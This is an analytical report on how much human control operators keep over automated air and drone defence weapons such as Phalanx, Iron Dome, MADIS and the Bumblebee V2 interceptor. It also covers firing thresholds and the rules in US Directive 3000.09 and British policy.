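The table below compares these raids with the queue by treating each as if its drones had arrived at even intervals and one operator had handled them all. The last column uses two minutes per drone, the longest time Pettyjohn and Campbell give for American soldiers to detect, identify and engage one manually. The ten hours for the Moscow region are an assumption.

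| Raid | Drones | Average gap | λ*s* at 10 s each | λ*s* at 2 min each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attack on the US brigade's bases, 2023–24 | 5 | 15 min | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| UAE, 6 March 2026, over 24 hours | 112 | 13 min | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Ukraine, March 2026, over 24 hours | 948 | 91 s | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| Moscow region, 16 November 2026, over 10 hours | about 600 | 60 s | 0.17 | 2.0 |

No country defends itself with one operator, and average arrival rates don't show the peaks. Moscow's mayor said 191 drones were intercepted on the approach to the city. If they came over an hour, one arrived every 19 seconds on average, and λ*s* for a single operator with 10-second approvals was about 0.5. If they came within 20 minutes, it was 1.6. A national total is of very little use for judging saturation without the number of drones that reached one crew's area at about the same time, which none of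 these reports gives.

Geography also spreads the work. Russia said it shot down 389 Ukrainian drones over 13 regions and Crimea in one night in March 2026, 56 of them in the Leningrad region (WTOP News, *Russia says it shot down almost 400 Ukrainian drones*, 2026). Ukraine deliberately divides the work among many crews. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe how it uses microphones on mobile phone towers to detect incoming drones by sound and direct mobile teams towards them. Gun trucks engage first, which saves scarce long-range missiles for use against faster weapons and drones about to hit something critical.

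### Time, sensors, interceptors or crews

The American bases are the best-documented case, and the number of drones was not the problem there. Between October 2023 and February 2024, one Army brigade defending eight bases shot down 93 of about 115 drones. The eight bases together faced roughly one drone a day, and the drones usually came alone or in pairs. The largest attack was five drones that came 15 minutes apart.

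Crews still ran short of time to decide, even with so few drones. At al-Tanf in Syria, the rules required visual identification before firing, and the first drone hit the base while the crew was still trying to identify it. One soldier later joked that anyone who waited to see a drone on camera would "see it all the way to the crash". The brigade then allowed crews to judge a track by its position, course, height and speed. This made approval faster but less thorough, which was a weakness because the militants had learned to send drones along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing.

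Soldiers told Pettyjohn and Campbell that detecting drones early was their biggest problem. Most of their radars reached only four miles, which left under a minute for the whole process, according to the study. A drone flying at 115 miles an hour takes about two minutes to cover four miles, so the figure presumably allows for late detection or the interceptor's flight. Defenders at Al-Asad, an Iraqi base with flat surroundings and radars that reached 12 miles, stopped 39 drones in a row. The brigade was also short of interceptors and moved them between bases almost every day.

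The outcome also depended on the crews. Most of the soldiers who shot down drones were not air defence specialists, and three of them shot down 28 of the drones. Their commander had ordered extra training and let junior officers decide how to respond, which presumably saved time because they didn't have to call a superior.

In the Red Sea, the clearest shortage was of ammunition. American forces shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones between November 2023 and January 2025. The Navy typically fired two interceptors at each incoming missile, and by the end of the campaign Navy Secretary John Phelan called its stocks "dangerously low". At least some salvos were small enough for crews to judge each target individually. When the Houthis fired four ballistic missiles at the destroyer USS *Stockdale*, the ship intercepted three and let the fourth go because it had veered off course. Pettyjohn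 and Campbell add, however, that sorting false tracks and telling friend from foe took up much of the operators' attention.

The Emirati figures are harder to interpret. Defences stopped 109 of 112 drones on 6 March (Ata, 2026, *UAE destroys 9 ballistic missiles, intercepts 109 drones on Friday*), but only 26 of 35 four days later (Anews, 2026, *UAE says 26 drones intercepted, 8 ballistic missiles destroyed*). If crews had run out of time to approve shots, the larger raid should have been harder to stop. But the nine drones that got through on 10 March may all have arrived in the same minute, or flown too low for the radar, and the ministry gave no explanation. A week earlier, it had said its stocks were sufficient but gave no numbers.

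Ukraine reported that it shot down or jammed 906 of the 948 drones in the March raid, or about 96%. This suggests that crews were not generally overwhelmed, though the figure comes from a government at war and doesn't separate drones shot down from drones jammed. The raid also continued past the usual night hours into the day, so crews may have needed relief shifts more than faster approvals.

None of these accounts describes a crew that detected its targets, had loaded weapons ready and lost only because it could not approve shots quickly enough. Such cases may have gone unreported, since armies have little reason to publicise how to overwhelm them. But on the public evidence, the commanders' argument is mainly about attacks they expect.

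Pettyjohn and Campbell explored such attacks in a tabletop exercise with scripted Chinese raids in a war over Taiwan. In one raid, three groups of six drones arrived two minutes apart. With the windows and approval times used above, λ*s* is only 0.5, yet a lone operator would still miss the sixth drone in every group by one second. Adding another operator would solve that. Another raid used a swarm of about 220 small armed drones. Approving a shot at each of them within 59 seconds would take 44 operators, which makes shot-by-shot approval unworkable at that scale.

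Automatic fire might not stop that swarm either. The study concludes that weapons which stop drones one at a time will eventually run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim fast enough, even if artificial intelligence directs them. It favours a high-power microwave weapon, which can disable many small drones at once within a few kilometres. One person could approve its use in time, but that single approval would cover every aircraft in the beam, and the pulse can also damage friendly electronics.

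## What fielded systems do automatically and what the operator can stop

Many of these weapons can run in either approval mode or supervised automatic mode. A ship's gun may fire at missiles on its own but require permission to fire at boats. What the operator can stop depends on the setting, the target and the projectile. Nobody can call back a shell, though a pilot may be able to steer an interceptor drone away at the last moment.

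Public information about these arrangements is patchy. Watts and Bode (2021) collected much of it in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, alongside their study of air defence. They count 28 systems, though the contents list has 27, and say that at least 60 states have operated them. They worked from manufacturers' marketing, ministry press releases, think-tank reports, news stories and other databases. They warn that descriptions of autonomy are sometimes vague or contradictory and that the rules under which crews use the weapons are uncertain.

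Their entry on the Crotale Next Generation, a French short-range missile system, is a good reason for caution. They class its operator as on the loop, with only a time-restricted veto. But the passage they quote in support describes automation from detection to tracking, with the operator having the option of "overriding the sensor automatically selected by the operational software". Choosing another sensor is not a veto on a launch, and the passage doesn't mention launching, so it doesn't establish the classification, though the classification may still be right.

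### Phalanx at sea

Phalanx has two radar antennas under the white dome above its gun. One searches the surroundings and the other tracks a single target more precisely. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the original version detects a target at about 6,000 yards (5.5 kilometres), acquires it at about 4,600 yards (4.2 kilometres) and opens fire at about 2,000 yards (1.8 kilometres). The mount turns at about 115 degrees a second, fast enough to turn halfway round in under two seconds, and the system takes about three seconds to react to a new target.

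At those distances, the gun fires its first shot about 12 seconds after detecting a 300 m/s missile and under 5 seconds after detecting an 800 m/s missile. An operator who relies on the gun's own radar has at most that long to prevent the shot. Later versions reach farther, which helps protect the ship but doesn't necessarily give the operator more time. If the gun opened fire at 4,000 yards without detecting missiles any earlier, the operator would have about 6 seconds against the slower missile instead of 12.

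An object triggers an engagement if it is approaching, is on course to hit the ship and is within the preset speed limits. Some descriptions give a broader course test, which an object also meets if it could still turn and hit the ship. A friendly jet at 300 m/s that turns at five times the acceleration of gravity flies a circle with a radius of about 1.8 kilometres (*v*²/*a*, with *a* at 49 m/s²). If it is 5 kilometres away and heading 20 degrees off the ship, it will miss by 1.7 kilometres on a straight course. However, it has ample room to turn towards the ship, so the system could engage it under the broader test.

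The speed limits also had a weakness in the first version, whose radar measured speed from the echo's frequency shift. A helicopter's spinning blades could make it seem to approach much faster than it was, so the system might have treated a slow, friendly helicopter as fast enough to engage. According to Naval Gazing, the next version's radar fixed this.

The tests do keep the gun from firing in some cases. Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles at the battleship USS *Missouri* in February 1991, but neither came close enough to trigger the ship's Phalanx. Later analysis found that the Phalanx had been tracking and would have engaged if the ship had been threatened.

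Once the gun fires, the tracking antenna follows the shells as well as the target. The computer works out how close the shells will pass and corrects the aim to bring that distance to zero. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. It replaces the gunner who watches where the shots go and adjusts the aim, and it is many times faster. It does not check the target's identity, so it makes the gun just as accurate against a friendly aircraft that has passed the tests for engagement.

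Operators control the gun from a panel near the mount or another in the ship's combat information centre. In automatic mode, the computer evaluates the target, opens fire, assesses the result and moves on, but the operator can break off the engagement with an override. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator then fires. The name is a little misleading, because the operator approves the shot but doesn't aim. A crew can also leave the gun in standby, which prevents it from firing at all. The crew of the frigate USS *Stark* did this in 1987 because they feared hitting something by accident.

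The operator can still stop the gun after it opens fire, but the override soon loses most of its value. If the target is 1.8 kilometres away and closing at 300 m/s, and the shells average 1,000 m/s, the first shell meets the target after about 1.4 seconds. By then, a gun firing 75 shells a second has fired roughly a hundred more. If the operator takes a quarter of a second to press the button, the gun fires another 19. Stopping the gun at once might save a friendly aircraft, but only if the early shells miss and the radar has not yet corrected the aim.

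The latest version, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. RTX, its maker, claims in *Last line of defense* that operators can use the new control stations to track and identify targets visually before engaging them. This is plausible for a boat that takes minutes to approach, but a missile that leaves 5 or 12 seconds gives the operator very little time to do this.

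In surface mode, the gun fires bursts of 50 rounds, with a pause after each to see whether the boat is still coming. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists a rate of 3,000 rounds a minute for such targets, so each burst lasts one second. The pauses give the operator repeated chances to stop. The search radar keeps looking for missiles during this time, and the system can engage them automatically, so a captain who wants human approval for every shot has to arrange this separately for boats and for aircraft.

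That choice may also arise away from the gun's own panel. On some American ships, a central self-defence system combines the sensor data and assigns the weapons. It can display a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons and launch decoys itself.

### Other ships' guns, and what makers claim

Goalkeeper, made by the Dutch subsidiary of the French group Thales, works like Phalanx, using one radar to detect targets and another to track them and direct fire. Its 30 mm gun is larger and fires 4,200 rounds a minute. Watts and Bode report that it can track up to 30 targets and queue up to four for engagement. According to Thales, it runs the whole process automatically, including the choice of the next target. After a Dutch modernisation programme that completed its sea trials in 2018, it reportedly switches targets faster, and operators can track and engage fast boats manually.

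The US Navy describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs every step from search to kill assessment autonomously, which seems to conflict with Thales's claim. The Navy may mean something narrower, since NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* notes that Phalanx combines all these functions in a single mounting, whereas many competitors spread them over separate systems. That difference would matter to a shipyard installing the weapon but not to its operator.

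According to one source in Watts and Bode's catalogue, the Russian AK-630M is completely automatic and needs no human supervision. According to another, an operator supervises it from a command centre. Both could be true, since an operator may still supervise a gun that can run without supervision. The catalogue doesn't establish how Russian crews normally set the gun, or how late they can stop it.

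SeaRAM keeps Phalanx's radar and control system but replaces the gun with an eleven-missile launcher, which can engage targets farther from the ship. The missiles home on the target themselves, so once one has launched, the operator can only stop the next from launching.

### Phalanx on land

At sea, a Phalanx fires solid tungsten darts, and those that miss fall into the water. On an army base, it fires over barracks, roads and often a town. The land version uses explosive shells with a tracer, a small charge that burns visibly in flight, and each shell destroys itself when the tracer burns out. This reduces the danger to people below, but fragments still fall, and a shell whose self-destruct mechanism fails comes down whole.

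The land gun also relies more on outside systems. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, Army sensors detect the incoming shell and a command network sounds alarms across the base. A fire-control subsystem predicts the shell's path, ranks the targets and directs the gun towards them. The alarms can be fully automatic at little risk because a false one only sends people to the floor for a minute, whereas a false engagement sends explosive shells over people living near the base.

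Public accounts of American practice in Iraq describe a further step, in which a soldier confirms that no friendly aircraft is in danger before the gun fires. This approval is easier to give than one that depends on identifying an unknown track, because a steeply falling object can quickly be recognised as a mortar shell. The soldier has to know where the helicopters are, and can monitor them all day before any attack begins.

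There may even be enough time for a person to decide. Suppose a mortar shell is in the air for 25 seconds. If the radar takes 4 seconds to find it, the gun has to hit it 5 seconds before impact, the gun's shells take 1 second to reach it, and the machine uses 3 seconds, about 12 seconds remain. These are round numbers, and a rocket fired from close by would leave less time. Still, the land version's targets are about as urgent as the ship version's, and its users seem to have kept a person in the sequence because a mistake is more serious on land.

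### Trophy and Iron Dome

Israel's Trophy, an active protection system for tanks, has radar panels that cover the area around the vehicle. If its computer calculates that an incoming rocket or missile will hit, the system turns a launcher towards the threat and fires a spray of metal fragments. According to its maker, Rafael, Trophy does not fire at projectiles that will miss.

The system fires each shot without human approval, and a rocket-propelled grenade fired across a street arrives too quickly for anyone to give it. A guided anti-tank missile fired from 2 kilometres away at 200 m/s takes 10 seconds to arrive, so a crew that learned of the launch immediately could in principle veto the response. They would probably have little reason to, since very few friendly objects approach a tank at that speed. The people at risk are soldiers on foot beside the vehicle, and the crew protects them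 by keeping them clear or by switching the system off beforehand.

Iron Dome works on a larger scale and leaves more for people to decide. Its radar tracks a rocket's climb, and a computer predicts where it will come down. If air resistance is ignored, a rocket launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* flies a distance of

*v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1% in measuring it shifts the predicted impact by about 2%, or 200 metres for a rocket that flies 10 kilometres. The real calculation includes air resistance and improves as the radar gathers more echoes, but a prediction made early enough to be useful always has some error. The defended areas on the system's map therefore need a margin round them.

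Iron Dome doesn't engage a rocket if its predicted impact is in open country. This saves interceptors and leaves the operator fewer rockets to deal with. If two in three are heading for empty fields, the operator has only a third as many to handle. But people have to draw the map the system uses and keep it current. If a reserve battalion camps in an empty field one morning, the system will still treat the field as empty until someone updates the map.

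Accounts differ on who releases the interceptor. Some say soldiers approve each launch, while others say the battery can fire automatically as soldiers watch. Both may be accurate, as with Phalanx, and the time available varies with the target. Residents of Sderot, next to Gaza, get about 15 seconds of warning, and the interceptor's flight uses up part of that, so an operator has very little time to act. People in Tel Aviv get around a minute and a half, so approving launches there seems quite feasible for a small salvo.

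### Guns that aim themselves at drones

Armies and manufacturers use the word "autonomous" for several abilities in counter-drone weapons. Some weapons aim themselves once a person has picked the target, others steer themselves into the target after launch, and a few are meant to pick the target as well. Only the last ability removes the operator's choice of what to attack, although the others can limit how late the operator can change that choice.

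Aiming is the least controversial function to automate because people are bad at it. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes three-quarters of a second to travel 600 metres, and in that time a drone crossing at 30 m/s moves more than 20 metres. The gunner has to aim that far ahead of the drone and, if the gun is on a moving vehicle, also correct for the vehicle's motion.

The US Army is adding a counter-drone capability to the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), a turret that a soldier controls from inside the vehicle. In *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, Barth (2026) describes an April 2026 test at Aberdeen Proving Ground in which the turret shot down small drones while the vehicle was moving. The software uses data from the vehicle's sensors to keep the weapon pointed at the drone. The project's deputy lead called the results promising, and the team plans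 later tests with faster vehicles and drones. Barth gives no hit rate and doesn't say who fired. The software, as he describes it, doesn't need to choose targets or pull the trigger.

A related Pentagon project would add target recognition. According to Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones*, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the American military, wants software for CROWS that tells drones from birds and speeds up engagement. The unit asks for detection beyond 600 metres and engagement at a minimum of 100 metres, against drones flying at 30 m/s or more. At 30 m/s, a drone flies from 600 metres to 100 in about 17 seconds, which is enough for a decision of ordinary length if the software raises the alert at once. The project would later extend to soldiers' own rifles. Its secondary targets are vehicles and people, and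 telling a threat from a bystander is much harder than telling a drone from a bird.

The US Marines' newest mobile air defence, MADIS (Marine Air Defense Integrated System), is a pair of armoured trucks that together carry a radar, cameras, jammers, 30 mm guns and Stinger missiles. The radar points a camera at a track, and a Marine judges the image. In the usual description, a Marine also fires the weapon, so the system operates in approval mode. The Marine Corps has reported successful live firings against drones, but such announcements are poor evidence of how often the system misses.

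In MADIS, a human must decide to fire either the gun or the Stinger missile, but the last chance to intervene depends on the weapon. The gunner can stop a burst of gunfire partway through. A Stinger steers itself towards the target's heat after launch, so the gunner can't call it off if the drone turns out to be friendly. At about 700 m/s, the missile reaches a drone 3 kilometres away in a little over 4 seconds.

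Ukraine has gone further in advertising automatic fire. Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun turret for defending cities and infrastructure against Shahed-type attack drones. Its fundraisers said in 2025 that it finds, tracks and shoots at drones with minimal human involvement, and credited a prototype with several kills. "Minimal" could mean that an operator presses a button for each drone, or only once at the start of the night. The kills, if the claim is right, show that the turret can hit a Shahed, but not how it would treat a Ukrainian interceptor drone chasing one, which it may well encounter over a Ukrainian city.

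### Interceptor drones and the 2026 Bumblebee tests

The Bumblebee V2, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, is a four-rotor drone weighing less than 20 pounds (9 kilograms) that destroys other drones by ramming them. In July 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, tested it with Army Rangers at Fort Benning, Georgia, for possible use in defending bases in the United States. Scher (2026) writes in the Army's own account, *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, that the drone tracks and intercepts its target autonomously "with operator oversight", but doesn't explain what the oversight consists of.

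Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026), the most useful independent description, suggests that the operator still does a good deal. Soldiers fly the drone by its camera, and a setting that holds it in position lets a less experienced pilot concentrate on locking onto the target. Recognition software then maintains the lock. The drone now controls its own speed in the final approach. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, the task force's senior enlisted adviser, called speed control the hardest part for any operator to master. He added that the operator now only has to adjust the speed slightly, so the pilot evidently still uses the controls at that stage.

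Rowley had been more confident in the spring. After a test with 20 paratroopers at Fort Bragg, Unmanned Airspace quoted him as saying that the drone could "lock on and engage an adversary drone autonomously". Yet the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, Paratroopers Test New Counter-UAS* (2026) described autonomous target identification as still under development at the time of that test. In July, Rowley saw "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet". Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reported that operators and Army officials thought the software needed more work before production.

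Janes's observations at Fort Benning support the later assessment. The interceptors brought drones down, but in one low-altitude attempt the software locked onto a target and then lost it. In a handful of others, the interceptor flew close and missed before it eventually hit. An operator said the software has trouble picking out a drone against trees and does better against blue sky. The targets flew preprogrammed paths, so they did not react to the interceptor as drones flown by human pilots might.

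Neither Janes nor the Army published a success rate. The improvement since spring is also hard to attribute, because both the pilots and the software changed. Rowley said that using much more experienced operators in July removed a variable. That is true within the July test, but the change in operators adds a variable when the results are compared with those from Fort Bragg. He wanted novices for the next assessment, which would be a better test because he considers the drone's main benefit to be that it doesn't need an expert.

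By 8 July 2026, the task force had evaluated the drone for a total of nine weeks that year. It had not yet decided whether to move to the next level of assessment, according to *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026). A contract worth up to $500 million was in place for Bumblebee and two other drones, but the Pentagon had placed no orders under it.

An interceptor of this kind gives the operator more control than a gun does, because launching it doesn't commit anyone to an attack. The operator can fly it closer, look through its camera and turn it away, and after a miss has time to think again before another pass. The time available to decide depends partly on the direction of approach. An interceptor flying at 80 m/s takes 10 seconds to close the last 300 metres when chasing a 50 m/s drone from behind, but only 2.3 seconds when the two meet head-on.

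All of this requires a working radio link and an abort command that the drone obeys during its final approach. The reporters at Fort Benning watched intercepts on live video from the drone, so a link existed there. Enemy jamming could cut it, and one of Janes's sources said that leaving out a high-end data radio helped keep the price down. The published accounts don't cover what a Bumblebee does if the link fails after it has locked onto a target. If it continues the attack, the operator can no longer stop it.

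Ukrainian crews use interceptor drones in large numbers against Shaheds. The pilot typically flies the drone towards a radar track, finds the target through the camera and attacks it. Some models steer themselves for the last part of the flight, but the pilot has still chosen the target. Automatic steering lets the drone hit even if jamming cuts the link in the last few seconds. That is its main attraction in Ukraine, but it also means the pilot may be unable to break off the attack.

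The table gives the arrangement that public descriptions best support for each weapon.

| System and setting | Control mode | Last point at which a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx at sea, automatic | Supervised automatic | Before the first shell; after that, the operator can only cut the burst short |
| Phalanx at sea, manual | Approval | The decision to fire, then cutting the burst short |
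| Goalkeeper | Supervised automatic | Probably as for Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Phalanx on land | Approval, by accounts of American practice | Clearance to fire, then cutting the burst short |
| SeaRAM, automatic | Supervised automatic | Before each missile launches |
| Trophy | Automatic, with no supervision of single shots | Switching the system off beforehand |
| Iron Dome | Approval or supervised automatic; accounts differ | Before the interceptor launches |
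| MADIS | Approval | Mid-burst for the gun; before launch for a Stinger |
| CROWS with automatic aiming | Probably approval | Mid-burst |
| Sky Sentinel | Unclear; its backers advertise minimal human involvement | Mid-burst, if someone is watching |
| Bumblebee V2, as tested in July 2026 | Approval of the target, then a partly automatic approach | Possibly until just before impact, while the link holds |
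| Ukrainian piloted interceptors | Approval | Just before impact, or when automatic steering begins if the pilot cannot override it |

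## Limits set in advance, and the rules that permit supervised firing

A gun in supervised automatic mode fires at anything that meets its preset conditions, so the people who choose those conditions make most of the decisions. They may have hours to think, while the operator may have four seconds. But they must choose before they know what will appear, and settings that suit the afternoon's air traffic may be wrong by evening.

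### What people can set

The simplest limit is a sector, a range of directions in which the weapon may fire. Every ship's gun has some forbidden directions because parts of the ship are in the way, and the crew may add others, such as the direction of a friendly ship alongside.

Speed and height filters work best together. Suppose a crew lets the gun engage only objects that approach at 200 to 1,000 m/s and fly below 300 metres. The speed limits exclude helicopters, which fly at 60 to 80 m/s, and the height limit excludes cruising airliners, which are fast enough but fly at about 10 kilometres. A sea-skimming missile meets both conditions, but so does a friendly jet returning low and fast.

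The same filters exclude some attackers. A 50 m/s attack drone is too slow to trigger the gun. A missile diving at the ship at 60 degrees and 800 m/s drops below 300 metres less than half a second before it hits.

Safe corridors are routes that commanders reserve for friendly aircraft, and the weapon doesn't fire automatically at anything inside them. Seen from the base it leads to, a corridor 2 kilometres wide takes up about 23 degrees of the horizon at a distance of 5 kilometres, or 6% of all directions. This gap is small unless the enemy knows where it is, as the militants who attacked American bases in Iraq and Syria did. A base can move the corridor from time to time or have a person judge every track inside it.

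Weapon control status is a standing order that applies to a whole unit or area. NATO forces use three levels. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including unidentified tracks.

The status is separate from the control mode, and the two don't always match. Phalanx doesn't identify its targets, so a captain who leaves it on automatic under "weapons tight" has in effect decided that anything fast and inbound is hostile, which may be reasonable far out at sea. "Weapons free" doesn't quite match the gun's behaviour either, because the crew must still spare aircraft it knows to be friendly, and a gun without IFF cannot do so by itself.

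The risk to friendly aircraft also depends on how long the weapon stays on automatic. Suppose a friendly aircraft meets the gun's firing conditions once every 200 hours on average. The chance that this happens at least once is about 0.3% during a 40-minute alert, and about 97% if the crew leaves the gun on automatic for a month.

### A frigate goes on alert

In a hypothetical case, a frigate leaves port with its gun in standby. At sea, the captain switches the gun to manual, its approval mode. The ship's helicopter is on patrol, friendly jets pass occasionally, and nobody has reported a threat.

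Then the crew detects a surveillance drone, the warning sign Rear Admiral Miguez described in the Red Sea, and expects missiles within five or ten minutes. The captain recalls the helicopter from 15 kilometres away, which takes a little over four minutes at 60 m/s. He asks the nearby carrier to keep its jets above 3 kilometres and checks that no airliner is due to descend through the area. He then switches the gun to automatic, but only for the 120 degrees facing the coast where he expects the missiles to come from.

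Nobody will approve the individual shots, but the captain has used his judgement about the helicopter, the jets and the airliners, and he had minutes to do it. A 12-second decision window would have been far too short for that.

The arrangement fails if the settings aren't updated when the situation changes. A damaged jet with a dead radio might return below the height the captain agreed with the carrier. If the ship's long-range radar detects it 40 kilometres away and it flies at 250 m/s, the crew has more than two minutes to switch the gun back to manual. If the crew first notices the jet at 5 kilometres, the gun may fire before anyone identifies it.

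Deciding when to switch automatic mode off is harder than deciding when to switch it on. A surveillance drone is a clear reason to switch to automatic, but there is no equally clear sign that the danger has ended. The captain may prefer to wait another hour, and the helicopter may need to take off again while the gun is still on automatic. He can close the sector it will use, return the gun to manual, or accept the risk.

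### The firing threshold

A simple formula can guide these choices. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the cost of a missed attack and *W* the cost of a wrongful shot. If the weapon fires, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*, because firing is a mistake only if the track is harmless. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *pM*. Firing loses less on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

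*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a wrongful shot, the threshold for firing is a 10% probability that the object is hostile. Up to nine in ten of the objects the weapon fires at could then be harmless, and firing would still minimise the expected loss. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

The formula assumes that every shot hits. If the weapon sometimes misses but is equally likely to hit hostile and harmless targets, the hit probability cancels out and the threshold stays the same.

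If only lives are counted, the threshold for firing is the probability that the track is hostile above which firing would cause fewer deaths on average than holding fire. If a missile would kill 18 people on average aboard a warship, and the track might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. At a base near an airport, where a small drone would kill one person on average and the track might instead be an airliner with 150 people on board, the threshold is 150/151, or more than 99%.

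The captain can also keep friendly aircraft away from the ship, so most of what still flies at it is hostile. The base has to accept the airport's traffic, and harmless aircraft there vastly outnumber attackers. The captain therefore has reason to use automatic fire during an alert, while the base has reason to require approval.

These features of ships and bases can change. If war closes the airport, the base's position becomes much more like the ship's. If a drone with a large warhead would kill 50 people in a barracks, the base's threshold falls to 75%, even with the airliners still flying. A warship in a busy strait, under an airline route, has some of the base's problems.

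No close-in gun is known to calculate *p*, so people have to choose filters that pass only tracks likely enough to be hostile. The average probability across those tracks can mislead them. Suppose half the tracks that pass the filters come from the sea, and 60% of these are hostile, while the other half come from a friendly airfield, and 1% of these are hostile. The average is about 30%, well above a 10% threshold, but firing at the tracks from the airfield would be a bad mistake. Separate settings for the two sectors avoid this.

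The formula also compares firing now with never firing, but a crew can often wait and look again. If 30 seconds remain before the last useful moment to fire, and a camera could settle the question in 10, the crew can avoid both losses. A low threshold therefore supports firing on doubtful evidence at the last useful moment, but gives little reason to fire earlier.

### What Directive 3000.09 permits

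The main American rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they do not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot.

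Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Both versions exempt some supervised defensive weapons from this review, on the terms set out in the table.

| Element | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weapon | "Human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" | "Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" |
| Permitted targets | "targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "materiel targets" |
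| Purpose | "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same words |
| Installations | "Static defense of manned installations" | "Static defense of installations with personnel", including networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Vehicles, ships and aircraft | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |
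| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for defending them | An exemption for defending those on operations, with no condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack |

The two conditions about the attack correspond to the shortages of time and operators described earlier. But the directive sets no number of seconds or targets, so it does not establish when approval becomes impossible. A weapon intended for such attacks can qualify even if on most nights it will be used against a single slow drone.

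The restriction to "materiel targets" keeps an exempt weapon from selecting a person on foot. It doesn't protect the pilot of a jet that the system has mistaken for a missile, because a crewed aircraft is equipment in the military sense and so can be a materiel target.

Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version drops "human" before "operator". But the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't by itself let software supervise the gun.

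Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged the update a clarification rather than a substantial change. That seems right for most weapons, but the exemption for local defence grew. A gun can now qualify while protecting a base several kilometres away or an unoccupied boat.

Including uncrewed boats in the exemption is odd given the threshold formula. Losing such a boat costs money but no lives, while a wrongful shot can still kill just as many people, so a weapon defending it should need stronger evidence before it fires. One possible justification is that a remote operator may lose the radio link and be unable to approve anything. The exemption only removes a review of the weapon, so a commander can still impose strict limits on its use.

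An operator-supervised weapon must be designed to let people "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button easily meets this requirement when the target is a slow drone, but a fast missile may leave no time to use it. The definition doesn't specify how often an operator must be able to use the button in time.

The directive classes a system as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 glossary gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of such a group and excludes a general type of target. An operator who approves a shot at each of the twenty drones now on the screen has therefore selected a group, but a weapon permitted to fire at every drone of that model until dawn counts as autonomous.

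Under the 2023 text, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a system intended to operate autonomously in any mode. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although they are capable of fully autonomous operation. New orders could therefore change how such a weapon operates without any modification to it.

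The 2012 directive, still in force in 2021, allowed supervised automatic fire against saturation attacks on crewed bases without a special senior review. Yet Colonel Pelini told reporters that year that his office lacked the authority "to have a human out of the loop". He may have meant only that some person had to stay involved. Other orders may also have required a person to approve each shot, but the directive alone doesn't support such a requirement.

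The earlier text required systems to complete engagements within a time consistent with people's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. The 2023 text adds a geographic area and other relevant constraints to the time limit. It also newly states that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon thus accepts some wrongful shots in principle, as under the threshold formula. It requires the risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure.

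### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline for the update was 3 September.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could put American and allied personnel at risk. He asked what protections would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the "compressed" timetable was part of his concern.

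No report of a finished update seems to have appeared by 4 December 2026, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity. Congress may also intervene. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee approved new provisions, which would need further approval to become law.

### British and Dutch policy

British policy since 2022 has required human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The Ministry of Defence accepts that this can mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through its operating limits. It therefore counts setting a gun's sectors and filters as human control, even if the person who set them is not supervising the gun when it fires.

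The ministry also maintains that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. That position is easier to maintain because Britain has no official definition of the term. For several years, British doctrine used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no ship's gun can do. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a workable definition, but the government declined.

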